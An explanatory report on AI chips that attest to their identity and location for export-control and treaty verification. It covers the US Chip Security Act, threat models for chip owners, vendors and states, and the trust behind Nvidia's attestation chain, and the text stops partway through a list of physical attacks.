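# Threat models and trust assumptions for AI chips that report on themselves

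## How chips report on themselves, and why governments want the reports

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres filled with advanced AI chips. A handful of firms design the best ones, led by the American company Nvidia, and the US government limits which countries may buy them. These limits are hard to enforce because chips are small and are still valuable in countries that aren't allowed to buy them. Governments have therefore become interested in getting evidence from the chips themselves. A chip would produce a signed message about what it is, where it is or how its holder has used it, and officials would act on that message.

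Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on AI chips, has licensed the sale of a thousand chips to a cloud company in Malaysia, and a year later an official wants to know whether they are still there. Someone could fly out and count them, or a server in Singapore could send each chip a random number over the internet and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret number that its maker stored in it. A correct signature that arrives within a few milliseconds is decent evidence that the chip is near Singapore.

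But the official now relies on several trust assumptions, which are things that must be true for the check to show what it appears to show, but that the check does not test. Somebody may have extracted the secret number and put it in another machine. The maker's design may have a flaw or a feature that the maker has not disclosed. One company designed the hardware under American law, and a different company physically holds the chips or may have sold them on.

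According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits.

### What a chip can report

The basic report, usually called an attestation, identifies the chip and describes the state of its software. A chip built to produce attestations contains a root of trust, a small part that holds the device key (a secret number unique to that chip) and measures the software before anything else runs. It measures software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. Much of what it measures is firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, which the vendor signs and can update.

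The chip receives a challenge, usually a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old answer. It combines the challenge with the fingerprints and signs the result with the device key. The signature supports only the claim that something holding this key produced the message after the challenge was sent, and that the message contains these fingerprints. It does not show whether the software behind the fingerprints has security holes.

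A location report adds evidence of where the chip is. The method that has attracted the most legislative attention times the chip's replies to a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds cannot have come from farther away than 150 × *t* kilometres. (Over optical fibre, where light is slower, the limit is closer to 100 × *t*.) The timing gives only a maximum distance. The method also depends on attestation, because without a signature from the right device key, the official learns only that *some* machine is near Singapore.

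A usage report is a record, sent to someone other than the chip's user, of how much or what kind of computing the chip did. It is the most intrusive of the reports because what a company runs on its chips is often its main secret.

With all of these, the chip keeps running regardless of what the message contains. Some proposals would also make a chip stop working on a remote command or if its licence isn't renewed. That would give someone control over the chip as well as information about it, and a buyer who would accept reporting may well refuse that control.

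### Who does what in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for this in 2023. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, known by its number as RFC 9334, divide the work into roles. In the Malaysian case they fall out like this:

- The *attester* is the chip. It produces the signed bundle, which the standard calls evidence.
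- The *endorser* vouches for the attester's key. Usually this is the manufacturer, which issues a certificate stating that a particular key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The *reference value provider* supplies the fingerprints of software that ought to pass, so that there is something to compare the evidence with. Again this is usually the manufacturer.
- The *verifier* checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprints against a written policy, and issues a result.
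- The *relying party* acts on the result. Here that is BIS, which might close the file or open an investigation.

The messages can travel by two routes. In what the standard calls the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the holder of the chip first gets a result from the verifier and then presents it to relying parties. The passport model is convenient, but it lets the holder choose when the check happens, so a relying party that cares where a chip is *today* would want a time limit on the result.

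These are roles, not organisations, and the standard allows one organisation to hold several of them. This matters a lot for AI chips, because the vendor designs the attester, endorses its key and knows which firmware is genuine. If the vendor also runs the verifier, the official in Washington is trusting a single company, however many signatures the report carries. That may be acceptable to an American agency that can subpoena an American company, but anyone else would have to take much more on trust.

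### What the reports are for

Governments' immediate purpose is to catch diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Vendors quickly lose track of their chips because they go into servers, which pass to distributors and then to data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

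Nobody outside the trade really knows how much smuggling there is. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs chip tracking, cites Financial Times reporting that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is at least 25,000 to 33,000 chips. In March 2026, US federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send AI chips worth $2.5 billion on to China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

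The two figures show that the trade runs to billions of dollars, which is more than an agency can police through in-person inspections, but neither is a proper estimate of the total. The first is a minimum, reported second-hand by a group with a position on the issue, and the second is what prosecutors allege about one scheme. The two may overlap, so adding them together or converting them to a yearly rate would be a mistake.

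A location report does not reveal who is using a chip remotely. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies renting computing power from foreign data centres full of Nvidia hardware. A chip in Malaysia can be where its licence requires and pass the timing check while running work for a company that could not have bought it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, issued an interim rule against this kind of rental on 16 November 2026. Enforcing such a rule requires some knowledge of who is using a chip or what for, which a landmark server cannot provide.

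The other purpose is to verify a treaty on AI computing, though no such treaty is in force. If two governments agreed to cap the computing that goes into any one AI model, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other has, which is a matter of identity and location, and whether any of them are working on a model that exceeds the cap, which is a matter of usage. People already discuss export-control records with such a treaty in mind. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, argues that the US government should have to keep a register of every exported AI chip, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later.

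This argument has some merit, but the register would help the United States more than China. The Commerce Department would keep it, so a Chinese treaty official would have to trust American records about American-designed chips. A register of exports would also leave out all the chips inside the United States, which that official would most want to count.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write this into law is the US Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later with seven cosponsors from both parties. Under Cotton's version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require, within 180 days, location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that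 a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

Supporters argue that tracking would let American companies sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. Industry groups worried about losing sales abroad, and one that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. By the end of August 2025, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2025) had extended the 180 days to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

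A later full text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in June 2026 as an addition to a larger bill. It requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. That means a country under a US arms embargo, as China is, or any other that the Secretary names. The definition of a mechanism is broad. It covers:

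- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location verification by timing replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

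In the second item, the Act uses "attestation" to mean a company's formal statement about its inventory, which doesn't require a chip to sign anything. Only the landmark-server method clearly involves a chip reporting on itself. The Secretary may vary the methods by region and by company, so the Commerce Department could satisfy much of the law with audits.

Audits also have weaknesses. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that a dishonest data centre with enough notice can hide violations before the auditors arrive. Commerce could close this gap, since the wording does not prevent it from writing short-notice visits into its rules. Auditors can also be refused access. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer in Southeast Asia, after some attempts to inspect shipments were refused.

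Between the first bill and the June 2026 text, the drafters relaxed most of the requirements:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Core requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | Any one of several mechanisms |
| Deadline for it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
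| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Secretary "shall" then require what it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Secretary "may" require them |
| Usage reports | Study of "workload verification methods" | No mention |
| Disabling chips | Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No direction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Register of exported chips | Optional | Optional |

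Some of the loosening came late. In the March 2026 committee text, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but in the June text it "may include" one. The June text also does not forbid kill switches, and states only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require them.

Two further clauses tie the scheme to existing hardware. The mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and the text does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. Any timing check would therefore probably run as software or firmware on top of the vendor's existing root of trust.

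The June deadlines run from enactment. If the law were signed on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The requirement itself would also take effect by then, but the stronger mechanisms might not be binding until the end of 2030. The Secretary could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, on finding, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness.

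The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would require only ten additional full-time staff at BIS and $12 million over 2026–2031. The new staff would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. If chips begin to send many location reports, someone else will have to do most of the checking, and the vendors are the obvious candidates.

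In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Its backers had spent the second half of the year trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that month that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing began. Her anonymous sources said that the Act had undergone "minimal changes". She describes it as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that it still allowed a choice of methods. Negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The June wording is therefore a guide to what Commerce may have to do, and the deadlines in particular could still change.

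## Stating who relies on which claim, and against whom

Whichever methods the Commerce Department chooses, an official will eventually have to decide whether to act on a chip's report. That decision requires a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protecting, against whom, and what those adversaries can do. Without one, the official can't say whether the chip is secure, because a chip that is very hard for a smuggler to subvert can be trivially easy for its manufacturer to subvert.

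Writing a threat model takes six steps, in this order, because the later ones use the answers to the earlier ones:

1. Name the relying party, which in the Malaysian case is BIS.
2. Write the claim as one sentence that an observation could show to be false.
3. List everyone who might want the relying party to get a wrong answer, or who could misuse the mechanism in some other way. Include the people who made the chip.
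4. Write down what each of them has access to and roughly what they can spend.
5. Decide how much cheating would matter, which might be one chip or ten thousand.
6. Put a price on both kinds of error: passing a diverted chip and flagging an honest one.

It is easy to get the second step wrong by writing a claim that is too vague to test, such as "The chips are safe in Malaysia." A testable version would be "At noon on 1 March 2027, each of the 1,000 device keys listed in the licence was within 500 kilometres of the landmark server in Singapore." If an inspector found one of those keys in Shenzhen at that moment, the claim would be false.

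Worded this precisely, the claim covers only the keys, which somebody may have moved to other machines, and only at a single moment. A 500-kilometre circle around Singapore includes part of Indonesia as well as Malaysia. If BIS also wants to know who is using the chips, it needs another claim and perhaps a different kind of report.

### Who could cheat, and how

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise an on-chip mechanism, including an ordinary company trying to evade a regulation. The definition is useful because an adversary need not be an enemy in the wider sense. But it fits the chip's owner much better than the chip's maker, because a vendor can ship a chip with an undisclosed feature without needing to circumvent anything.

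The table gives a fuller list of seven parties, classified by their position in the life of the chip, and sets them against three harms. A false report gives the relying party a wrong answer. A hidden function does something that the people it affects don't know about. One example is a backdoor, a hidden way to read from, alter or disable a product. Refusal of service stops a lawful user from using chips they are entitled to use.

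| Adversary | False report | Hidden function | Refusal of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | Extracts a device key and answers from another machine | Spies on the cloud customers who rent the chip | Cuts those customers off |
| The vendor | Certifies a key that belongs to no genuine chip | Designs one in, or adds it in a firmware update | Stops issuing updates or certificates |
| A vendor insider | Sells or misuses a signing key | Slips code into a component | Revokes or deletes keys |
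| The vendor's home government (whose law binds its headquarters and staff) | Orders the vendor to certify something false | Orders the vendor to add one and keep quiet | Orders the vendor to withdraw support |
| A foreign intelligence service | Steals the vendor's keys, or breaks the chip in a laboratory | Plants one through the vendor's network or a supplier | Destroys keys, or disrupts the network so that honest chips fail |
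| The factory and assembler | Keep copies of device keys | Alter the circuit during production | Build in a fault that appears later |
| The verifier's operator | Passes a chip that failed | Uses the reports to map the owner's facilities | Fails a chip that passed |

The entries list what each party's position might let it attempt. They don't estimate how likely a party is to try, and some attempts would be far harder than others.

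The owner has a great advantage because it holds the chip for years and can buy spares to practise attacks on. An exporting state may also be unable to inspect the chip. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study of sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, concludes that nobody can confirm the physical security of chips once they are inside China.

The vendor needs no laboratory to attack the chip, because it wrote the firmware and holds the keys that sign it. An insider may have some of the same access without needing a large budget. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) repeats a warning from the hardware-security literature that one malicious employee can compromise a component that ends up in many products. The factory and assembler roles involve many companies, since a semiconductor firm can have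 more than 16,000 suppliers, according to ACM Queue (2020). The verifier's operator can attack without touching a chip.

Bellemare also lists what users of current confidential computing have to take on trust. (Confidential computing means hardware features that isolate a workload from the machine's owner and attest to that isolation.) Users trust that:

- the design is as secure as the vendor claims;
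- the factory built that design;
- nobody learned the root of trust's secret during manufacture;
- a person holding the chip can't extract the secret cheaply;
- computations don't leak data through side channels such as power consumption;
- nobody can forge an attestation.

The first three assumptions concern people who handle the chip before its owner receives it, so a threat model that lists only smugglers leaves at least half of the assumptions unexamined.

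### How hard they will try

Published threat models mostly describe the chip's holder, and they differ on how determined and how rich that holder is. CNAS considers three contexts, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Judging by the labels, in the first context hardly anyone attacks the mechanism, in the second the holder cheats only if it expects to go undetected, and in the third the holder doesn't care who finds out.

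CNAS argues that the right defence depends on the context. Tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves lasting marks, may be enough where somebody can inspect the chips occasionally. Tamper-proof hardware, which resists the interference itself, would reduce the need for inspections. Tamper-evident hardware is a good fit for a Malaysian cloud company with a valuable licence to lose, but not for a smuggler who already has the chips in China, because no inspector will come to look for the marks.

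In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts adversaries by resources instead. Commercial actors mostly attack the logic, for example by modifying firmware that the chip checks poorly. Well-funded groups outside government can buy equipment to infer secrets from a chip's power use, or to disturb its voltage at the right moment so that it skips a check. States have laboratories where they can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari concludes that protection needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups, and to leave evidence when a state cheats.

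A budget is a sensible standard for the chip's owner, but a poor guide to what anyone higher up the supply chain can do. A vendor employee with access to a signing key may be able to do cheaply what a state laboratory would find slow and expensive. The threat model should therefore list an adversary's access separately from its budget.

RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, published an 81-page working paper on these mechanisms in January 2024. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, distinguishes the export-control objectives a mechanism could support, the threats it might face, the attack vectors that might compromise it, and the measures that would counter those attacks. Separating threats from attack vectors is useful because an insider, a foreign intelligence service and a smuggler can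 all use the same vector, such as a stolen signing key.

Ansari quotes the RAND paper on the security features in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Nvidia designed them for clouds that several customers share, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The likely attackers in a shared cloud are other customers, whom the owner of the building keeps away from the hardware, but under export controls the main suspect is the owner.

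### One mechanism, different verdicts

Suppose Nvidia writes, signs and distributes the location software for its chips and also runs the verifier. For BIS, the main adversary is the chip's owner, and BIS can subpoena Nvidia. If extracting a device key costs more than a smuggler would earn from it, BIS may reasonably accept the mechanism.

The buyer in Malaysia could also benefit from the same software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that location checks could give owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips and are complying with export controls. They also warn that such mechanisms must not leak the owner's trade secrets or give outsiders access to its data.

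The buyer relies on its own claim, which is roughly that the software sends only timing replies and that nobody can use it to stop the buyer's chips. The adversaries for this claim are the vendor and the vendor's home government. Either could make the claim false through the next signed firmware update, so inspecting the current version isn't enough. The mechanism therefore fails for a buyer who won't take the vendor's word.

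A Chinese treaty official would be worse off still. The official might rely on the claim that the United States has no more than 10,000 advanced chips outside its declared data centres, which makes the US government the adversary. That government could pressure the vendor to certify false reports, or keep some chips off the list so that nobody sends them a challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires treaty checks to work even against states determined to conceal violations. It counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips.

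Making the device key harder to extract would help BIS a good deal but would do almost nothing for the buyer or the treaty official, who distrust the people who installed the key.

### How much cheating matters

The relying parties also differ in how many diverted chips matter to them. Any diverted chip may breach a licence, but export controls are meant to prevent the harm that comes from large numbers of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes circuits that stop a chip unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

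The proposal covers two kinds of attacker. The main one is a well-funded group outside government, for instance a clandestine project with $1 billion that wants to unlock chips without being noticed. In the more ambitious threat model, the attacker is a state that has the chips and attacks them openly, perhaps with secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses or involvement in the chip's manufacture. Petrie also requires that nobody can use the circuits to block legitimate work, steal data or alter computations, which covers much of what a buyer would worry about.

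Baker and colleagues set a somewhat lower threshold for treaties, at thousands of AI chips used for several months. O'Gara and colleagues say frontier developers typically have more than 100,000 H100s. A threshold of 10,000 is a judgement about what somebody could do with that many chips. It should probably fall over time because, as Ansari notes, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability.

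Current smuggling would already exceed it. At the price assumed earlier, the Financial Times figure for three months of 2025 is equivalent to at least 25,000 chips. Fifty missing chips at each of 200 sites would also add up to 10,000, though no single site would look alarming.

A single compromised chip may be enough to harm the buyer. If one of a company's 10,000 chips has a hidden function that leaks the company's AI model, the model is no longer secret, and it makes little difference that the other 9,999 work as they should.

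### Breaking every chip at once

A threshold stated as a number of chips is of little use unless the reader knows how the effort of cheating grows with that number. Some attacks defeat one chip at a time, so the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip. In others, which security engineers call class breaks, one compromise defeats a check on every chip of a type.

Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND papers, compares two kinds of attack. If every chip had the same programming flaw that let an attacker run any code, the attack would be very cheap to repeat. If each chip had its own key, and extracting it took custom equipment every time, the total cost could be much higher. Rohlf argues that a mechanism has to force attackers into the second situation, where their costs grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

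In an invented comparison, the chip-by-chip attack costs $2 million for a laboratory, plus $20,000 per chip for labour and ruined parts. The class break costs $20 million to find and then $10 per chip to apply.

| Chips defeated | One by one | Class break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $22 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | $202 million | $20.1 million |

The two attacks cost the same at about 900 chips. A smuggler with fewer chips would spend less using the laboratory, but at Petrie's threshold the class break costs about $2,000 a chip, a tenth of the laboratory's $20,200. At $20,200, the attack could easily cost more than the extra money a smuggled chip brings in, and a commercial smuggler would then give up.

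If Petrie's $1 billion project bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it would have $600 million to $700 million left, or $60,000 to $70,000 per chip, to spend on breaking them. Even a mechanism with no class break would have to cost about three times as much to defeat as in the invented example before the project ran out of money.

Ansari thinks that individually editing or probing thousands of chips is economically implausible even for states. The more serious danger from a state, on this view, is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture that spreads through a whole production run. That is also a class break, and those who work on the chips before sale are best placed to cause it, since a vendor, for example, wouldn't need to spend $20 million looking for a flaw in its own product.

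Petrie suggests limiting the damage from a stolen authorisation key by using different keys for different batches of chips. If 10,000 chips came in ten equal batches, a thief with one key could unlock only 1,000. Separate keys don't address a flaw in code that all the batches share. For that, CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from running until its holder installed the corrected version. Rohlf expects patching to be harder than in ordinary software because the adversary holds the hardware. If the holder can first use the flaw to disable the update requirement, the module can no longer force them to install the patch.

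### False alarms

The check can miss cheats, but it will also fail some honest chips. If diversion is rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases of diversion.

Suppose that a verifier checks 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 50. It flags 95% of the diverted chips and, by mistake, 0.1% of the honest ones. All four numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

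- true alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, or about 48;
- false alarms: 99,950 × 0.001 = 99.95, or about 100;
- share of alarms that are real: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 99.95) = about 32%.

The check correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 honest chips, but two-thirds of its alarms are still false. That share depends heavily on how common diversion is, which nobody knows in advance. If 500 chips were diverted, about 83% of the alarms would be real, compared with fewer than 5% if five were. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% in the original case would also make about 83% of the alarms real.

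Real error rates are hard to find. Ansari found no published study giving a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power consumption, and argues that regulators need that rate before they base decisions on the method. It is reasonable to require a false-alarm rate for location checks too.

With these figures, an official who acts on alarms will be wrong about 2.1 times for each time they are right. Acting is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a real diversion is more than 2.1 times the harm of troubling an honest owner. Asking for serial numbers and photographs easily meets that condition, but suspending a company's licence over one alarm probably doesn't.

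How much each error matters depends on who bears the consequences. A missed diversion mostly harms BIS, while a false alarm mostly harms the buyer. In a treaty, a false accusation could end the agreement, and a missed violation could put the honest side at a disadvantage. False alarms also take staff time. A weekly check at these rates would produce about 5,200 of them a year, and the ten extra people the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need would have other work to do.

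These figures are averages, which stay the same even if errors are not independent. But the official could see very different results in a particular week, because chips share network routes, firmware versions and landmark servers. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a server might fail in one round out of a thousand and flag every honest chip at once, or the same 100 chips in one badly connected data centre might fail every round.

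Whether a second check is useful depends on what caused the false alarms. If the errors are independent, repeating the check on the flagged chips leaves about 45 real cases and almost no false ones. If the cause is a slow connection that nobody has fixed, the same 100 honest chips fail again and the official learns nothing. An inspection or a check over a different route would be more informative, since it wouldn't share the fault.

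Misses can also be linked. If the verifier missed each of the 50 diverted chips independently, it would almost never miss them all. But if the chips sit in one warehouse and the same trick hides them all, a 95% detection rate could mean a one-in-twenty chance of missing every one. If the smuggler has a class break, the 95% rate no longer applies. The verifier would flag none of the diverted chips, and the official would spend the week investigating about 100 false alarms.

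## Checking the chain behind an attestation

An attestation is a chain of steps that begins in a factory, perhaps years before an official sends the first challenge. A fault at an early step can still end in a normal-looking pass. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the obvious example, since the export-control dispute is mostly about them and Nvidia has published a fair amount on how they attest.

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two generations of the GPUs Nvidia sells for AI. The H100 belongs to the older one, Hopper. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing and attestation on the newer Rubin chips as well.

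### Making and certifying the key

A chip signs with a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public number. Everything later in the chain depends on nobody else having the secret number, so it matters who could have seen it when it was created.

*ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes key injection, a common practice in which someone generates the key outside the chip and then burns it in. Whoever does this can keep a copy. The chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise in its circuits, ideally only after it reaches its owner, because as many as ten parties can have access to it during packaging and testing.

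Nertney and Mandakolathur write of a key "fused onto the GPU", meaning that it is stored in microscopic links that can change only once. A relying party can learn from this where the key is, but not who generated it. Fuses can hold either a secret injected into the chip or a key the chip generated itself, and Flashbots gives Intel as an example of the first and Apple as an example of the second.

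If someone did keep a copy of the key, inspecting the chip wouldn't reveal it, because copying a key doesn't physically change the chip as adding a malicious circuit does. Outsiders might learn of the copy only if two machines answered with the same key, which a careful thief would avoid.

Nvidia then certifies the public key. Its public web service, Device Identity Services, provides the certificates used for attestation. An outsider can confirm that Nvidia signed a certificate. However, a corrupt employee might take money to issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and that certificate would look the same as a real one.

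Flashbots counts copied keys and fake certificates among the most obvious weaknesses in the chain. BIS could reduce the risk of fake certificates by recording the device keys in the licence at the time of sale. A fake key created later wouldn't be on that list, but a copy of a listed key would still match.

### Starting up and answering a challenge

When a server powers up, the GPU checks its firmware before running it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that secure boot blocks any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, and that the hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

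Here the relying party needs Nvidia's engineers to be competent as well as honest. The first code to run measures the code that comes after it, so a flaw in that first code could let altered firmware report the fingerprint of an approved version, and the relying party would see an ordinary pass.

Outside researchers can look for such flaws, but their scrutiny falls well short of a full audit. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the system together from scattered documents and experiments. The kernel module, which is driver code inside the operating system, was the only open-source component, so the researchers could modify and observe it. They offered reasoned speculation about some parts that their experiments couldn't reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later review, also describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. In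 both cases the researchers reported security findings to Nvidia.

Once the chip is running, a verifier can challenge it. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user who had read the company's published toolkit code sets out the sequence:

1. Generate a fresh random number.
2. Ask the driver for a report. The driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which supplies signed measurements.
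3. Fetch the chip's certificate.
4. Check that the certificate leads back to Nvidia and that nobody has revoked it.
5. Check the report's signature against the certificate.
6. Compare the measurements, which cover the driver and the chip's start-up firmware, with Nvidia's reference values.

The question in the post's title is a fair one, because someone can read the code, follow all six steps and still be unsure what software the driver measurement covers.

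The random number requires the least trust of anything in the sequence, because the verifier can pick it. If the verifier reuses numbers, old reports will pass, but anyone who can examine its code can find that mistake. The messages travel through a machine that the chip's holder controls, so the holder can block or delay them, but can't alter the signed report without invalidating the signature.

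The six steps establish that a genuine chip responded, which is usually all a cloud customer wants to know. BIS wants to know whether a particular chip responded, so its verifier needs a seventh step that compares the chip's identity with the list in the licence.

### Who gives the verdict

Nvidia offers to do most of the checking itself. The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service compares a chip's evidence with reference values and returns a signed verdict, which anyone can confirm came from Nvidia. Nvidia also signs and hosts the reference values, and the wider Nvidia Attestation Suite includes the service that answers queries about revoked certificates. By default, Nvidia therefore acts as endorser, reference value provider and verifier, and keeps the revocation list.

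Customers can do some of this work themselves. Nvidia supplies a local verifier and toolkits in several programming languages, and the IETF describes a public address where users can download the reference values, including those for network cards and switches.

Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily provide an independent check of an Nvidia GPU. Intel describes its Trust Authority and Nvidia's service as two independent verifiers, but Nvidia's service checks the GPU, using Nvidia's own reference values. Trustee is a separately maintained verifier that customers can host themselves, but Nvidia's instructions for using it with Nvidia GPUs include configuring it to call Nvidia's service.

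| Question | What a customer can do | What still rests on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply fresh? | Choose the random number and confirm that it comes back | Only the secrecy of the key |
| Did a genuine chip sign it? | Verify the signature and certificate locally | That each certificate matches one real chip |
| Is the firmware the approved version? | Download the reference values and compare | That the approved version is sound and has no hidden function |
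| Is the key still valid? | Look up the certificate's revocation status | That the list is complete and fair |
| Has anyone copied the key? | Nothing | The honesty and care of Nvidia and its suppliers |

Local checking guards against a verification service that passes bad chips or fails good ones, but it still relies on Nvidia. Nvidia supplies both the chip's certificate and the values its firmware has to match, so a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened would pass. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a host that has started up its machines has implicitly trusted the hardware vendors to have done the right thing. They claim too much when they add that attestation confirms that the vendors did. Attestation is much better at showing that nobody after Nvidia has changed the firmware.

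Revocation is similarly limited, because a stolen key can be revoked only after somebody discovers the theft. A revocation list could also cut off an honest owner, who would see the revocation but couldn't check the reason for it.

Nvidia runs its verification service inside a secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that can produce its own attestations. This gives customers some evidence about the software that judges their chips, although the evidence depends on the same kind of technology. The service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. The same data-collection notice covers the service that supplies reference values, so checking locally may not avoid the collection entirely. A buyer who worries about the vendor's government should count this as a disclosure. BIS might welcome the data, though an IP address is weak evidence of location because users can easily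 disguise it.

### Built for a different suspect

Nvidia's attestation grew out of confidential computing. A typical user might be a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company and doesn't want that company's staff to read its patient records. The hospital's work runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that modern TEEs aim to protect a workload even when an attacker fully controls the system's software.

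Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" on the hardware in Nvidia's threat model but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells test equipment, threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

This is usually a reasonable trade-off for the hospital, because a large cloud company has guards, vetted technicians and a reputation to protect. Bellemare notes that even some blockchain projects, which would rather not trust anyone, propose running TEEs only at a cloud provider. They must then trust the provider to keep physical attackers away.

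Under export controls, the party guarding the chips is also the one under suspicion. The hospital could at least choose a host with a good reputation, but BIS is checking the chips because it isn't sure it can trust their holder.

Nvidia's threat model also excludes denial of service, which matters just as much here. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of a host that cuts a customer's network access or disconnects the GPU's power. The hospital would notice either one immediately and complain. A smuggler's easiest way to avoid the check, however, is to disconnect the chip so that it never receives a challenge.

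The holder can also switch off the confidential mode. With the mode on, Nvidia's software lets programs run on the GPU only after a successful attestation. But Nvidia engineers, writing in ACM Queue, describe a control bit on the H100 that a software tool can set to turn the mode off, and the chip still works without it. An export-control check therefore needs a legal duty to respond, with a missing response counted as a failure. This duty need not slow honest owners down much. Nvidia claims that AI models run at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on, though that figure is the best case.

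### What physical access has broken

Three sets of results published in the autumn of 2025 show how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters:

- *Battering RAM*, by a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham, defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors for someone with physical access and cheap equipment, and AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its threat model.
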